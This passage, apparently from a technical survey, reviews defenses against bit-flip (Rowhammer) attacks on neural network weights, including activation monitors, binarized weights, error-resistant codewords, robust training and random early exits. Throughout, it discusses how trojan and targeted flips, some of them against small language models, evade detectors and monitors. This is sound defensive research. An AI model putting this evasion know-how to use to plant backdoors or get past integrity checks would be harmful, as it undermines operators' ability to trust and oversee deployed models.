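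Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, measure more than the range. Their design adds counters to an accelerator that record statistics for each layer, including the mean and variance of its activations, the share close to zero, how heavy the tails of the distribution are, and how far the pattern has drifted from a stored clean profile. The defense then works in three stages:

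1. A classifier, trained beforehand on runs of clean and attacked models, judges whether the statistics look like those of an attacked model.
2. If they do, the system computes the average relative change in each layer's statistics, and flags layers whose change is more than two standard deviations above the mean.
3. In the flagged layers, it resets every weight that lies too far from the layer's clean mean to that mean. This requires storing only two numbers per layer, with no clean copy of the weights.

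The tests covered image classifiers and small language models, with random flips, progressive bit search, and sign flips in the largest weights. On three ImageNet classifiers, the detector was right 95% to 96% of the time for progressive bit search and 88% to 90% for random flips. These are some of the recovery results:

| Model | Flips | Accuracy before attack | After attack | After repair | Detection |
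|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 15 | 69.8% | 0.1% | 67.4% | 97.8% |
| ViT-B, an image transformer | 20 | 85.0% | 25.0% | 81.0% | 93.0% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | 100 sign flips in large weights | 93.1% | 29.3% | 46.9% | 97.2% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B, a language model | 100 | 67.3% | 22.0% | 27.0% | 82.0% |

Repair works poorly after sign flips, probably in part because of the reset rule. Flipping the sign of a floating-point weight doesn't change its magnitude. If the layer's mean is near zero, the flipped weight is about as far from the mean as the original was, so a threshold strict enough to catch it also resets healthy large weights. Rahaman and colleagues also list a recovery figure of 94.1% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the same 29.3% accuracy after the attack. The recovery figure is higher than the model's clean accuracy, so it can't be accuracy after repair.

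Detection was weaker for flips that do less damage. With 32-bit weights, it was 95% to 98% accurate for exponent bits but only 70% to 75% for mantissa bits, with false alarms in 10% to 15% of cases. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 91.3% reported for a single random flip. If random flips are spread evenly over 32-bit weights, nearly three-quarters hit the mantissa, so the overall rate would be about 79%.

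Detection accuracy was 94.3% on ResNet-18 and 93.8% on ViT-B against adaptive attackers, who chose both bits and inputs to keep the statistics normal. Rahaman and colleagues don't report how much accuracy these models lost, so it is unclear how much damage the attackers gave up to stay hidden.

The counters and the classifier sit on the chip, where Rowhammer cannot reach them. In a design for a 28-nanometer chip, they increased energy use by 2.4% to 2.6%, chip area by 3.4% to 3.9% and inference time by 9% to 12%. With only 20 counters, the added time fell to about 6% and detection accuracy was 93.6%. However, the detection rates come from a software version with three large classifiers running on a GPU, while the hardware figures are for a much smaller neural network trained to imitate them. Nobody has reported how accurately the small network detects attacks.

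False alarms may be a bigger obstacle in practice. An intact weight always passes a checksum, but this detector raised false alarms in roughly 3% to 4% of cases in tests with random flips. If it checked every frame from a camera running at 30 frames per second, it would raise about one false alarm per second, and each could trigger an unnecessary repair. Combining results from many frames would reduce false alarms but delay the warning. A change in the inputs, such as nightfall, could also shift the activations, a problem that Rahaman and colleagues leave to future work.

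### Flips that act only on chosen inputs

In most of the BARE-AI detection tests, the model's accuracy had already collapsed. None of the reported tests used a triggered attack that left ordinary answers intact. TBT, a trojan attack of this kind, changes only the last layer. On ordinary images, every earlier layer would produce the same activations as in the clean model, and the last layer's activations would change only slightly. The trigger patch would alter the activations when it appeared, but any unusual image might also alter them.

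Measuring accuracy would not help much either, because live inputs usually have no labels and TA-LBF's accuracy drop is only 0.09 points. For a classifier that is right about 70% of the time, distinguishing that drop from chance variation would take around a million fresh labeled images.

Decoys have an advantage here because the check depends on where a flip lands rather than its effect. The decoy check detected T-BFA in every run, although T-BFA barely affects other classes. Liu and colleagues say their method also defeats TA-LBF, but they leave to future work trojan attacks such as ProFlip, which alter the input as well as the weights. An attack confined to the last layer would go unnoticed if that layer had no decoys.

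An operator worried about triggered flips therefore needs to check all the weights. Monitoring behavior is still useful, because a flip in the program's code or an error in the calculation can produce wrong answers even when every weight is correct.

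## Are weights stored in fewer or differently coded bits harder to corrupt?

Checking every weight exposes a flip, but the flip does its full damage until something repairs it. A defender can also change how the weights are stored, so that one flip does less harm or an attacker needs several flips to turn one valid weight into another. Networks whose weights take only two values, the best-studied example, resist attacks on accuracy much better than 8-bit networks do, but they lose some clean accuracy and offer little protection against targeted attacks. Codes in which valid weights differ in several bits don't reduce accuracy, but they take up 50% to 125% more memory.

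### How far one flip can move a weight

Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by about the size of the layer's largest weight, even if the weight was close to zero. If the largest weight is 0.5 and the average magnitude is 0.05, the change is about ten times the size of an average weight.

Using fewer bits doesn't help by itself. With 4-bit weights, which run from −8 to 7, the scale becomes 0.5/7, or about 0.071. The top bit is worth 8 steps, so flipping it moves the weight by 0.571, slightly more than before. In *RA-BNN*, Rakin, Yang and colleagues (2025) attacked ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with quantized weights and activations. Progressive bit search needed 20 flips at 8 bits, 18 at 6 bits and 25 at 4 bits.

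A binarized weight is either +α or −α, so it can be stored in one bit. The scale factor α is usually the average magnitude of the layer's weights before binarization, which is 0.05 here. Every flip in the layer therefore moves a weight by 2α, or 0.10, about a fifth of the 8-bit figure. The advantage comes from removing the outliers. In the 8-bit format, one unusually large weight sets the scale for the whole layer and so makes a top-bit flip in every other weight more harmful. In a binarized layer, such a weight raises α only a little.

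### Training a network with two-valued weights

Replacing a trained network's weights with their signs would usually ruin its accuracy, so the network has to learn with binarized weights from the start. *Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (He, Rakin and colleagues, 2020) proposed this binarization-aware training as a defense. The training software keeps a precise copy of every weight, computes the network's answers with the binarized version, and uses the resulting errors to adjust the precise copy. After training, only the signs and one α per layer remain.

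One step needs a workaround. The sign function is flat everywhere except at zero, so its gradient is zero and gives the training nothing to follow. The simplest remedy is to pretend during backpropagation that the function passes its input through unchanged. Rakin and colleagues use a smooth function that gradually turns into the sign function:

f(z) = k × (√2·t·z − sign(z)·t²z²/2) if |z| < √2/t, and k × sign(z) otherwise

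During training, t rises from 0.01 to 10, and k is the larger of 1/t and 1. At the start, the function is almost a straight line, and a weight of 0.1 becomes 0.14. At the end, the same weight becomes 0.91, and every weight above 0.141 becomes 1.

He and colleagues report that progressive bit search needed 19.3 times as many flips to push a protected ResNet-20 below 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 480.1 times as many for VGG-11. Rakin and colleagues, a group that shares several authors, later measured a much smaller increase. Their 8-bit ResNet-20 failed after 28 flips and the version with binarized weights after 89, about three times as many. Chance may explain part of the gap. When Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024), in *DeepNcode*, ran the search 100 times on an 8-bit ResNet-20, it took 8 to 57 flips, so a ratio based on a few runs can easily be far off.

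Even 89 flips would be hard to carry out with Rowhammer. ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, which fill roughly 34 KB once binarized, or nine memory pages. The attacker would need about ten flips at chosen positions in each page, while GPUThor's densities correspond to at most 1.4 flips per page, counting flips at any position. An attacker may still be able to do it by getting the operating system to move a page repeatedly and adding one flip each time. Wang and colleagues flipped ten chosen bits of an 8-bit model this way on a real PC. Each flip took tens to hundreds of seconds, so at 100 seconds each, 89 flips would take about two and a half hours. An operator who reloads the weights every hour would undo the flips before the attacker finished.

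Binarization reduces clean accuracy, and the loss grows with the difficulty of the task. ResNet-20's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.7% to 89.0%. When Wang and colleagues binarized two architectures for four datasets, accuracy fell by between 1.3 and 11.2 percentage points, with the largest drop, from 54.6% to 43.4%, for ResNet-32 on Tiny-ImageNet. The defender also has to train the network from scratch, so an operator who downloads a pretrained model and doesn't have the training data can't use the method.

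### Gentler versions

He and colleagues also proposed piece-wise clustering, a relaxed form of binarization that keeps the 8-bit format. It adds a penalty to the training loss that pulls each layer's positive weights toward their own average and its negative weights toward theirs:

penalty = λ × Σ over layers [ Σ (w⁺ − μ⁺)² + Σ (w⁻ − μ⁻)² ]

Here w⁺ and w⁻ are the layer's positive and negative weights, μ⁺ and μ⁻ are their averages, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is very large, the layer ends up with only two distinct weight values.

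Suppose a layer has the weights 0.02, 0.04, 0.30, −0.10 and −0.06. The positive weights average 0.12 and the negative weights average −0.08, and the squared distances from these averages sum to 0.0496. The weight 0.30 contributes 0.0324 of that, or about two-thirds, so training shrinks it first. This weight also sets the scale, so shrinking it makes every top-bit flip in the layer smaller. The network can still use many different values, so it should lose less accuracy than with full binarization, but the protection is also weaker. According to Velčický and colleagues, clustering raised the number of flips needed on an 8-bit ResNet-20 by a factor of only 2.09.

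Weight reconstruction, which Li, Rakin, Xiong and colleagues proposed in 2020, changes the weights during inference instead. As Wang and colleagues describe it, the method spreads the change in a flipped weight over several weights. The benefit depends on the activations those weights multiply. If a flip changes a weight by e and that weight multiplies an activation o, the neuron's sum changes by o × e. If the software spreads e evenly over a group of weights, the sum changes by e times the group's average activation. An attacker prefers weights that multiply large activations. If the flipped weight's activation is 3 and the group's average is 0.5, spreading shrinks the error to a sixth. If all the activations in the group are equal, spreading doesn't reduce the error. An attacker who knows the groups could therefore look for one with a high average activation. Wang and colleagues consider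 the method less effective than binarization.

### Binary activations and a wider network

RA-BNN makes the activations binary as well as the weights, so a neuron passes on only the sign of its sum. Rakin and colleagues found that corrupting a ResNet-20 with binary weights and activations took 1,080 flips, which is 12 times as many as with binary weights alone and about 0.4% of its weights.

Many of the flips probably don't change the sign function's output. Suppose a neuron adds 100 terms, each +1 or −1, and the sum is +20. Flipping one weight can lower the sum only to 18, which leaves the neuron's output unchanged. The attacker needs to flip eleven of that neuron's weights to make the sum negative. In an ordinary network, even the first flip changes the neuron's output.

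But the accuracy of this network was only 82.3%, more than ten points below the 8-bit version. Tripling the number of channels in every layer brings a binary ResNet-20 close to 8-bit accuracy, though it makes the model nine times as large, because the number of weights between two layers depends on the channels in both. Adding channels alone does little for security, as an 8-bit ResNet-20 with four times the channels needed 36 flips instead of 28.

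Rakin and colleagues therefore let training decide which layers to widen. Each possible extra channel has a mask, which is a trainable number. The software adds random noise to this number so that training tries different choices, then converts it to 0 (leave out) or 1 (include). When the set of channels stops changing, the software fixes the network's shape and trains only the weights. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed 29 to 104 times as many flips against the finished networks as against the unprotected ones. On ImageNet, 5,000 flips reduced accuracy from 60.9% to 37.1%, while an ordinary binary network fell from 51.9% to 4.3%. Rakin and colleagues describe this as completely defeating the attack. That's too strong for a loss of 24 points, though 5,000 chosen flips are far more than any demonstrated attack on a model has made.

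Velčický and colleagues object that RA-BNN makes the model about four times larger. They seem to be comparing it with the binary network before widening. Four times as many weights at one bit each would take half the memory of the 8-bit original, which fits Rakin and colleagues' claim that RA-BNN is smaller than the 8-bit model.

### Targeted attacks on binarized networks

The tests described so far all measure how many flips it takes to ruin accuracy. Wang and colleagues, however, concluded that binarization can make targeted attacks easier. In their experiments, the trojan attack TBT needed 206 flips on an ordinary model but only 50 on the binarized version to reach a similar success rate.

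That pair of numbers calls for some caution because Wang and colleagues mention it only in their introduction and don't name the model. The settings they list for TBT let it change ten weights, or at most 80 flips at 8 bits each, so the 206 apparently comes from different settings. Their detailed experiments limit the attacker to 50 flips and compare success rates. The table below averages those rates over the eight combinations of two architectures and four datasets.

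| Attack | Ordinary 8-bit model | Binarized weights | RA-BNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBT (trigger, last layer) | 80% | 81% | 52% |
| TA-LBF (one chosen picture, last layer) | 81% | 100% | 99% |
| ProFlip (trigger, any layer) | 88% | 79% | 79% |

Results varied widely around the averages. With binarized weights, TBT succeeded more often than on the ordinary model in five of the eight cases and less often in three. Its success rose from 64% to almost 100% on VGG-16 trained for STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, but fell from 100% to 63% on ResNet-32 for Tiny-ImageNet. RA-BNN reduced TBT's success in five cases, in one of them from 96% to 26%. The results for TA-LBF were the clearest. It already succeeded every time on the ordinary ResNet-32, and both kinds of binarization raised its success on VGG-16 from 52–81% to more than 90%. So binarization doesn't always make targeted attacks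 easier, but it isn't a reliable defense against them.

Wang and colleagues don't explain why binarization helps the attacker, but several causes are plausible.

- An attack like TBT works out new values for a few weights and then writes them with flips. Two unrelated 8-bit numbers differ in four bits on average, but a binarized weight never takes more than one flip. Rewriting 50 weights would then take about 200 flips in one format and 50 in the other, which is close to the reported pair.
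- The effect of a flip on a class's score is the activation times the change in the weight. Binarization limits the change in the weight, but TBT designs its trigger to make the chosen activations large. Even RA-BNN leaves the inputs of the last layer unbinarized.
- Many binarized networks keep the first and last layers in a more precise format, as Rakin and colleagues point out. TBT and TA-LBF flip bits only in the last layer, so a network of that kind wouldn't limit them at all.
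- A binarized network may separate the classes less clearly, as its lower accuracy suggests, which would leave a smaller gap for the attacker to close on any one picture.

Supporters of binarization could reply that the same number of flips can take more effort in a binarized model. TBT changes the weights that lead to one class. The Tiny-ImageNet version of ResNet-32 has 256 of these weights, which take up 256 bytes in the 8-bit format but only 32 bytes when binarized. An attacker would have to make 50 flips within those 32 bytes, and GPUThor found at most three flips in 16 bytes. This is a good argument if the attacker has to make all the flips at once, but a weaker one if the attacker can keep moving the page. Rakin and colleagues, whose conference version of RA-BNN appeared two years after Aegis, still measure robustness by the number of flips that reduces accuracy to 10%, which is of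 little use to an operator judging the risk of targeted attacks.

A binarized weight is a single sign bit, so attacks that pick sign bits to flip without using gradients apply directly to these networks.

### Storing weights as codewords

In DeepNcode, Velčický and colleagues keep the network's weight values and change only the bit patterns that represent them. They first ran 7,500 attacks on ordinary 4-bit and 8-bit models to see which changes attackers make. In the 8-bit models, 80% of the changed weights had a flipped top bit. In two's complement, flipping that one bit moves a value to the other side of zero, for example from 5 to −3 in the 4-bit format. DeepNcode stores each weight as a longer codeword and gives such pairs of values the codewords that differ in the most bits.

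In the shortest code for 4-bit weights, a weight takes up seven bits. The defender chooses a codeword for each of the four original bits, with seven 1s for the top bit:

| Original bit | 1000 | 0100 | 0010 | 0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeword | 1111111 | 1100101 | 0010111 | 1001011 |

The software encodes a value by XORing the codewords of its 1 bits. The number 5 is 0101, so its codeword is 1100101 ⊕ 1001011 = 0101110. The number −3 is 1101, which differs only in the top bit. XORing in the top bit's codeword inverts all seven bits, giving 1010001. Changing 5 to −3 therefore takes seven flips instead of one.

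Any two codewords differ in at least three places, so one or two flips always leave an invalid pattern, which the decoder can report. The network computes with the same values as before, so it needs no retraining and loses no accuracy.

| Original weight | Stored length | Extra memory | Fewest flips between two codewords | Average increase in flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 7 bits | 75% | 3 | 6.6 times |
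| 4 bits | 8 bits | 100% | 4 | 7.5 times |
| 4 bits | 9 bits | 125% | 4 | 7.6 times |
| 8 bits | 12 bits | 50% | 3 | 11.3 times |
| 8 bits | 13 bits | 62.5% | 4 | 11.4 times |
| 8 bits | 14 bits | 75% | 4 | 12.4 times |

Unlike binarization, the 12-bit code improved resistance to targeted attacks about as much as to untargeted ones. The targeted attack TA-LBF needed 6.2 bit flips on average against an ordinary 8-bit ResNet-20 and 74 against one using the 12-bit code.

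However, the last column overstates the protection. Velčický and colleagues did not attack the encoded models. They took the weight changes that each attack had made in the ordinary model and counted how many flips the same changes would need in the new code. An adaptive attacker would look for other changes. In the seven-bit code, −8 is 1111111, which is only three flips from the codeword for 5. Those three flips move the weight by 13 steps, more than the 8 steps of a top-bit flip in the ordinary format. An attacker who knows the code can therefore make a larger change with three flips instead of using seven to make the original one. The 8-bit codes probably have the same weakness, since their closest codewords are also three or four flips apart. The codes guarantee only that changing a weight takes at least three or four flips. At three flips per weight, TA-LBF would need about 19 flips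 on ResNet-20, fewer than the 24 that DeepHammer allowed.

The flips would still have to land in the right places, which is probably the stronger protection. SECDED memory can fail when three flips hit the same 72-bit word, whereas with the 12-bit code all three must hit the same weight. For every 64 bits of data, there are 59,640 ways to choose three cells from one SECDED word but only 1,760 ways to choose three from the same 12-bit codeword, so a successful combination is at least 34 times rarer if weak cells are scattered at random. DeepNcode uses 50% more memory, compared with 12.5% for SECDED, but it also works on small devices that have no ECC.

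Decoding a 4-bit ResNet-20 also took 0.31 milliseconds, while inference took 0.83, so decoding before every inference would add 37%. Velčický and colleagues suggest decoding once every 1,000 inferences, because Rowhammer is slow. Using a rate of 0.31 flips per second from earlier work, they estimate that an attack on the encoded model needs at least 11 seconds. They seem to have multiplied the number of flips by the rate. Dividing gives almost two minutes for the 36 flips in their example, which strengthens their argument.

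Infrequent decoding has a drawback, though, because between rounds the software works with a decoded copy in the ordinary format. If that copy is in DRAM, one flip in a top bit does its usual damage until the next decoding, which for this small model comes within about a second. Larger models take longer per inference and would need more frequent decoding. The scheme also depends on nobody tampering with the decoding routine. That is a reasonable assumption for a small device that runs its program from flash memory, which Rowhammer doesn't affect. On a server, the routine is in DRAM, and a single flip in its code could undo the protection for every weight it decodes.

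## Can training or fine-tuning prepare a network for flipped bits?

A defender can train a network to give good answers even when some of its weights are wrong. Binarization and clustering also need retraining, but they restrict the values a weight can take, whereas this method keeps ordinary 8-bit or floating-point weights. It works very well against random errors. It also helps against flips an attacker chooses to ruin accuracy, though how much depends on the network and the task. There is much less evidence that it helps against targeted attacks.

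### Training with random bit errors

This training method comes from work on saving energy. Lowering the voltage of the on-chip memory that holds an accelerator's weights saves power but makes some cells fail. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021), in *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, trained classifiers to work at such voltages. An attacker who can lower a chip's voltage causes the same errors, and SECDED can't correct them all because it corrects only one error per word. If 1% of bits are wrong, a 64-bit word has a 13.5% chance of containing two or more errors.

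Each training update has five steps:

1. The software clips every weight to a fixed range, such as −0.1 to 0.1.
2. It quantizes the weights to 8 bits.
3. It computes the loss and its gradients on a batch of images with the intact quantized weights.
4. It flips each stored bit with probability p and computes the loss and gradients again with the damaged weights.
5. It adds the two sets of gradients and uses them to update a precise copy of the weights, which never contains flips.

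Each training batch gets new random bit flips. Flipping begins only after the ordinary loss falls below a set level, because flips from the start can prevent the network from learning. Each update needs two passes through the network instead of one, so training takes roughly twice as long.

Stutz and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with SimpleNet, a classifier with 5.5 million weights, or 44 million bits. The table lists its accuracy after random bit flips.

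| Training | No flips | 0.5% of bits flipped | 1% | 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization only | 95.7% | 88.7% | 68.0% | 31.4% |
| Weight clipping | 95.2% | 93.1% | 91.1% | 87.8% |
| Clipping and random flips | 95.1% | 93.6% | 92.6% | 91.4% |
| Clipping by layer and random flips | 95.4% | 94.4% | 93.6% | 93.0% |

With 440,000 wrong bits, the best version lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from clipping. Training rewards confident answers, which need large differences between the class scores. If no single weight can be large, the network has to add up many weights to produce those differences, so no one weight matters much. Shrinking all the weights tenfold would not help by itself, because the scale factor would also shrink tenfold and a flip would do as much relative damage as before. Stutz and colleagues checked this explanation by training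 a clipped network to be only 90% confident, which raised its error rate with 1% of bits flipped from 13.1% to 29.4%.

Small details of the number format also mattered. Many programs convert a weight to an integer by cutting off the fraction instead of rounding. In a 4-bit network with clipped weights, this choice changed clean accuracy by only half a point. But after random flips in 0.05% of the bits, the rounded version was still 94% accurate, while the other was no better than chance.

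Mapping the weak cells of one memory chip and training the network on exactly those errors can leave it vulnerable to other error patterns. When Stutz and colleagues trained on one fixed pattern with 2.5% of bits flipped, the network's error rate was 7.9% on that pattern but 14.1% when only some of the same flips occurred. A network trained this way would also be poorly prepared for a different machine.

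The bit error rates in these tests are far higher than Rowhammer's. GPUThor's densest result works out to about 0.004% of bits flipped. But random flips at such low rates can still harm some untreated models. On Tiny ImageNet, a rate of only 0.001% raised the classification error of an ordinary 8-bit ResNet-18 by more than seven percentage points.

### How unlikely a random process is to find the critical bits

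Progressive bit search broke an 8-bit ResNet-18 with 13 flips among 93 million bits. If 100 bits flip at random, the expected number that fall on those 13 is

100 × 13 / 93,000,000 ≈ 0.000014

so the chance of hitting even one is about 1 in 70,000. If every bit flips with a probability of 1%, the chance that all 13 flip is 0.01¹³, or 1 in 10²⁶.

A search with different images would find harmful bits beyond those 13. But even if 10,000 bits were equally harmful, a hundred random flips would hit one of them only about 1% of the time, and the attack needs to hit around a dozen. Random tests therefore almost never include the kind of combination an attacker would use.

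The SimpleNet version with quantization only was still 94.5% accurate after 44,000 random flips, or 0.1% of its bits. When Stutz and colleagues chose the bits, 160 flips reduced the same network's accuracy to 8.8%, no better than guessing. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in language models in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* Mean accuracy was 57.3% after random flips, compared with 5.2% after flips in bits that their search had picked for causing harmful answers.

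A single flip can sometimes cause serious damage, although the calculation assumes it takes several. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) ran 500 trials on OPT-125M, a small 8-bit language model, flipping a random 0.03% of its weight bits each time. In 26 trials (5.2%), the model became nearly useless at predicting text. They traced some of these failures and found single bits that could cause the collapse alone. If every failure had such a cause, about 180 fatal bits among the model's hundreds of millions would be enough to explain the failure rate.

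### Training on flips that an attacker would choose

Adversarial training usually means training a network on inputs that someone has manipulated to cause errors, so the network is not trained with damaged weights. Bit-flip adversarial training flips bits in the weights instead. At each update, the software searches for the most harmful flips, applies them to a temporary copy of the weights, and adjusts the network to perform better despite them.

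Stutz and colleagues report that He and colleagues, who proposed binarization as a defense in 2020, concluded that training on adversarial flips was not promising. Search time may have been part of the reason. On SimpleNet, progressive bit search took one to two seconds per round, and each round added only a few flips. At five flips per round, finding 160 flips would take at least 32 seconds. Training needs a new search for every batch, so 250 passes through CIFAR-10 with 128 images per batch would take more than a month.

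Stutz and colleagues used a faster search that changes all the bits at once. It starts from a few random flips and moves every weight in the direction that raises the loss. It then keeps the changes only in the weights that moved most, up to the flip budget, and only the highest changed bit in each. A round takes 0.15 to 0.2 seconds regardless of the flip budget, and training uses ten rounds per batch. By the same arithmetic, training would take about two days.

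The next table lists accuracy after the worst of 80 attacks on each model. The CIFAR-10 model is SimpleNet, and the Tiny ImageNet model is a ResNet-18.

| Training | CIFAR-10, no flips | 160 flips | 320 flips | 640 flips | Tiny ImageNet, no flips | 80 flips | 160 flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization only | 95.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 8.8% | 63.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Weight clipping | 94.7% | 79.5% | 39.2% | 16.1% | 62.6% | 45.5% | 17.1% |
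| Clipping and random flips | 94.6% | 85.3% | 66.1% | 19.6% | 57.7% | 41.9% | 23.3% |
| Clipping and chosen flips | 94.5% | 84.8% | 73.8% | 22.6% | 62.2% | 47.1% | 38.9% |

On CIFAR-10, training with random flips did almost as well as training with chosen ones. An ordinary network's tolerance of random errors is a poor guide to its tolerance of chosen flips, but this network was trained at an extreme error rate. At p = 2%, each update flipped about 880,000 bits, including 110,000 top bits. On the harder Tiny ImageNet task, training with random flips lowered clean accuracy by five points, while training with chosen flips lowered it by only one and gave better protection. By 240 flips, though, every version's accuracy was below 4%.

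These results are encouraging because even 80 flips is more than three times DeepHammer's budget of 24, and the defense adds nothing to inference time. Some of the protection may depend on the architecture, however. SimpleNet used group normalization, which rescales activations using statistics of the current input. Many image classifiers, including standard ResNets, use batch normalization, which relies on averages stored during training. When Stutz and colleagues used batch normalization in the clipped SimpleNet instead, 160 flips from progressive bit search cut accuracy to 10.5%, compared with 85.2% for the group-normalized version. The figures in the table therefore can't be assumed to hold for a standard ResNet.

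The measured protection also depends on the attack. Progressive bit search needed 2,253 flips on average to break the SimpleNet trained on random flips, but the faster search brought the same kind of network below 20% accuracy with 640. The undefended network kept 91.5% accuracy after 320 flips spread over all layers and chosen only to raise the loss, but fell to chance accuracy after 320 flips chosen to push every image into one class. Stutz and colleagues call the second attack targeted, but it makes the network misclassify nearly all inputs, so an operator would notice it.

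### Flat loss surfaces

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that people developed to make networks more accurate on new data. It favors weights around which the loss changes slowly, so that a small change to the weights does little harm. Each update first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

δ = ρ × ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

Here w is the list of all weights, ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss, and ρ is the length of the move. The software then computes the gradient at w + δ and uses it to update the original w. Like random-flip training, this takes two passes per update. SAR is a version of this method designed for bit errors.

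The difficulty is that a flip isn't a small change. A common value of ρ is 0.05. Spread over the 11.7 million weights of a ResNet-18, a move of that length changes a typical weight by about 0.000015. If the layer's largest weight is 0.5, a top-bit flip changes one weight by about 0.5, which is more than 30,000 times as much. Close to the trained value, the extra loss from changing one weight by Δ is roughly

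g × Δ + ½ × h × Δ²

where g is the weight's gradient and h is the curvature, which SAM tries to keep low. A top-bit flip changes the weight by 128 times as much as a lowest-bit flip, so the curvature term is 16,384 times as large. A flat surface keeps the harm from low-order flips tiny. For a top-bit flip the formula may not hold at all, because the surface can be flat near the trained weights and steep further out.

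Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) seems to help against small disturbances spread over many weights. *SAMSON* (2022) scales SAM's weight perturbations to each layer's range of weights, and together with aggressive clipping it made networks more robust to weight noise. *FlatENN* (2023) found that quantized networks trained to have many zero activations were up to 11.13% less accurate under memory faults than standard quantized ones. It attributed this to their sharper loss surfaces and applied SAM to them. But *Hessian-Aware Training for Enhancing DNN Resilience to Bitwise Corruptions in Their Parameters* (Pranto, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that SAM did not make networks more resilient to flipped bits.

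Training that reduces curvature directly, using the second derivatives of the loss (the Hessian), worked better. It left 20% to 50% fewer bits that could each destroy 90% to 100% of accuracy if flipped alone. The paper's 2025 version reports that attackers needed two to three times as many flips to reach the same goal, with no loss of clean accuracy. The gain is modest because an attacker who can search the whole model needs only one of the remaining fatal bits. Removing half of the fatal bits might matter more against a Rowhammer attacker who can reach only a few positions.

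In *FAT-RABBIT*, Pourmehrani, Bahrami and colleagues (2024) also try to train a network with few highly influential weights. They add a variant of SAM called M-SAM, designed for the large changes that bit flips cause. Like the other training methods, their method needs no extra hardware.

### Limits on activations

A defender can also stop a damaged weight from sending very large values through the network. Most image classifiers use ReLU, a function that replaces negative sums with zero and lets positive ones through. A clipped ReLU also replaces values above an upper limit with either the limit or zero. The defender runs clean data through the trained network, records the usual range of each layer or neuron, and uses it to set the limits. Brief fine-tuning can then adjust them. Low limits block more errors but also cut off normal activations, which reduces the undamaged network's accuracy.

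Suppose a neuron's sum is normally 3 and is clipped at 6. If a flip in an FP16 weight turns 0.01 into 655 and the weight multiplies an activation of 2, the sum jumps to more than 1,300. Clipping cuts it to 6, which removes much of the damage. If the weights are instead in the 8-bit format and the largest is 0.5, a top-bit flip changes the weight by 0.5 and the sum by 1. The sum becomes 2 or 4, which is below the limit, so clipping has no effect. The range alarm in the DeepDyve tests often failed for the same reason.

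An attacker who knows the clipping limits could choose flips that keep activations below them. Clipping also doesn't protect the last layer, where TBT and TA-LBF flip bits, because that layer's outputs are the class scores, which usually don't pass through a ReLU.

*Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations* (Fuengfusin and Tamukoh, 2024) limits the weights instead. Before using a stored weight, the software passes it through a function such as tanh, which limits every value to between −1 and 1. A few epochs (passes through the training data) of fine-tuning adapt an existing model to this change. Floating-point models then withstood random flips in one of every 100,000 bits, a rate that reduced unprotected models to guessing. In a 32-bit ResNet-18, that would be about 3,700 flips. But a weight that a flip has pushed from 0.01 to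 1 is still a hundred times too large, so an attacker who chooses which bits to flip could probably do serious harm with several flips.

### Targeted attacks

All these training methods minimize the average loss over many images. Flips that make the network misclassify one image hardly change that average, so training barely penalizes vulnerability to them. Rahaman and colleagues likewise judge that training on injected flips is less effective against targeted or adaptive attacks.

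Wei, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed *ALERT* as a lightweight defense specifically against the class-to-class attack T-BFA. Such a defense would still need testing against TA-LBF and trojan attacks. Wang and colleagues use robust training in Aegis only for the extra exits they add to a network.

As with binarization, the defender needs the training data. Retraining a small classifier may take a day or two. Liu and Chen point out that robust retraining requires additional optimization at the scale of a language model and may make the model worse at its ordinary tasks.

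## Does changing the path or position of the computation defeat an attack planned in advance?

Robust training produces a fixed model, which an attacker with a copy can study at length. Progressive bit search, TBT, TA-LBF and ProFlip all choose the bits to flip offline and rely on the deployed model doing the same calculation with the same weights in the same places. A moving-target defense randomly changes one of these while the model is in use, so that the planned flips no longer have the intended effect.

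Aegis, by Wang and colleagues, varies the layer at which each input leaves the network. HammerDodger, from Northeastern University, varies where the weights sit in memory, and *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) varies the location of both weights and program code. All three work well against attacks planned on the undefended model. Attackers who planned around Aegis still succeeded in 31% to 41% of attempts on average, and the other two defenses have faced only weaker tests of this kind.

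### Leaving the network at a random layer

TBT and TA-LBF flip bits only in the last layer, so their flips do nothing to an input that gets its answer earlier. Aegis gives inputs that chance by building on the shallow-deep network, an existing design for saving computing time. It works in five steps:

1. The defender attaches a small extra classifier, called an internal classifier, to each hidden layer. It has one convolutional and one dense layer, and it turns the hidden layer's activations into a full set of class scores.
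2. The defender freezes the original weights and trains only the internal classifiers.
3. For each input, the software randomly draws three to five exits from the internal classifiers and the original last layer.
4. The input runs through the network to the first exit drawn. If that exit's confidence in its top class exceeds a threshold, between 0.80 and 0.95 depending on the model, the software returns the answer and stops.
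5. Otherwise the input continues to the next exit drawn. If none is confident enough, the last one drawn gives the answer anyway.

Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and the software draws exits 4, 9 and 13. The confidence at exit 4 is 0.55, so the input continues. The confidence at exit 9 is 0.86, so the layers after it don't run.

Drawing the exits at random matters because inputs otherwise tend to leave through the same few. When Wang and colleagues gave a VGG-16 for CIFAR-100 fixed early exits, more than 75% of images left through three of about 15 exits, so an attacker could concentrate on those. Random draws spread the images almost evenly. When three exits are drawn from 15, the original last layer is included in one draw out of five, so at most 20% of inputs can reach it.

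A flip in a hidden layer is harder to avoid because it can affect every exit after it. The defender therefore also trains the internal classifiers on activations from a damaged copy of the model. To make this copy, the defender ranks the bits by their gradients on ordinary images, flips the highest-ranked ones, and repeats the ranking on the damaged copy. Each internal classifier learns to give the right answer from both intact and damaged activations. This training lowered ProFlip's success rate by about seven percentage points on average.

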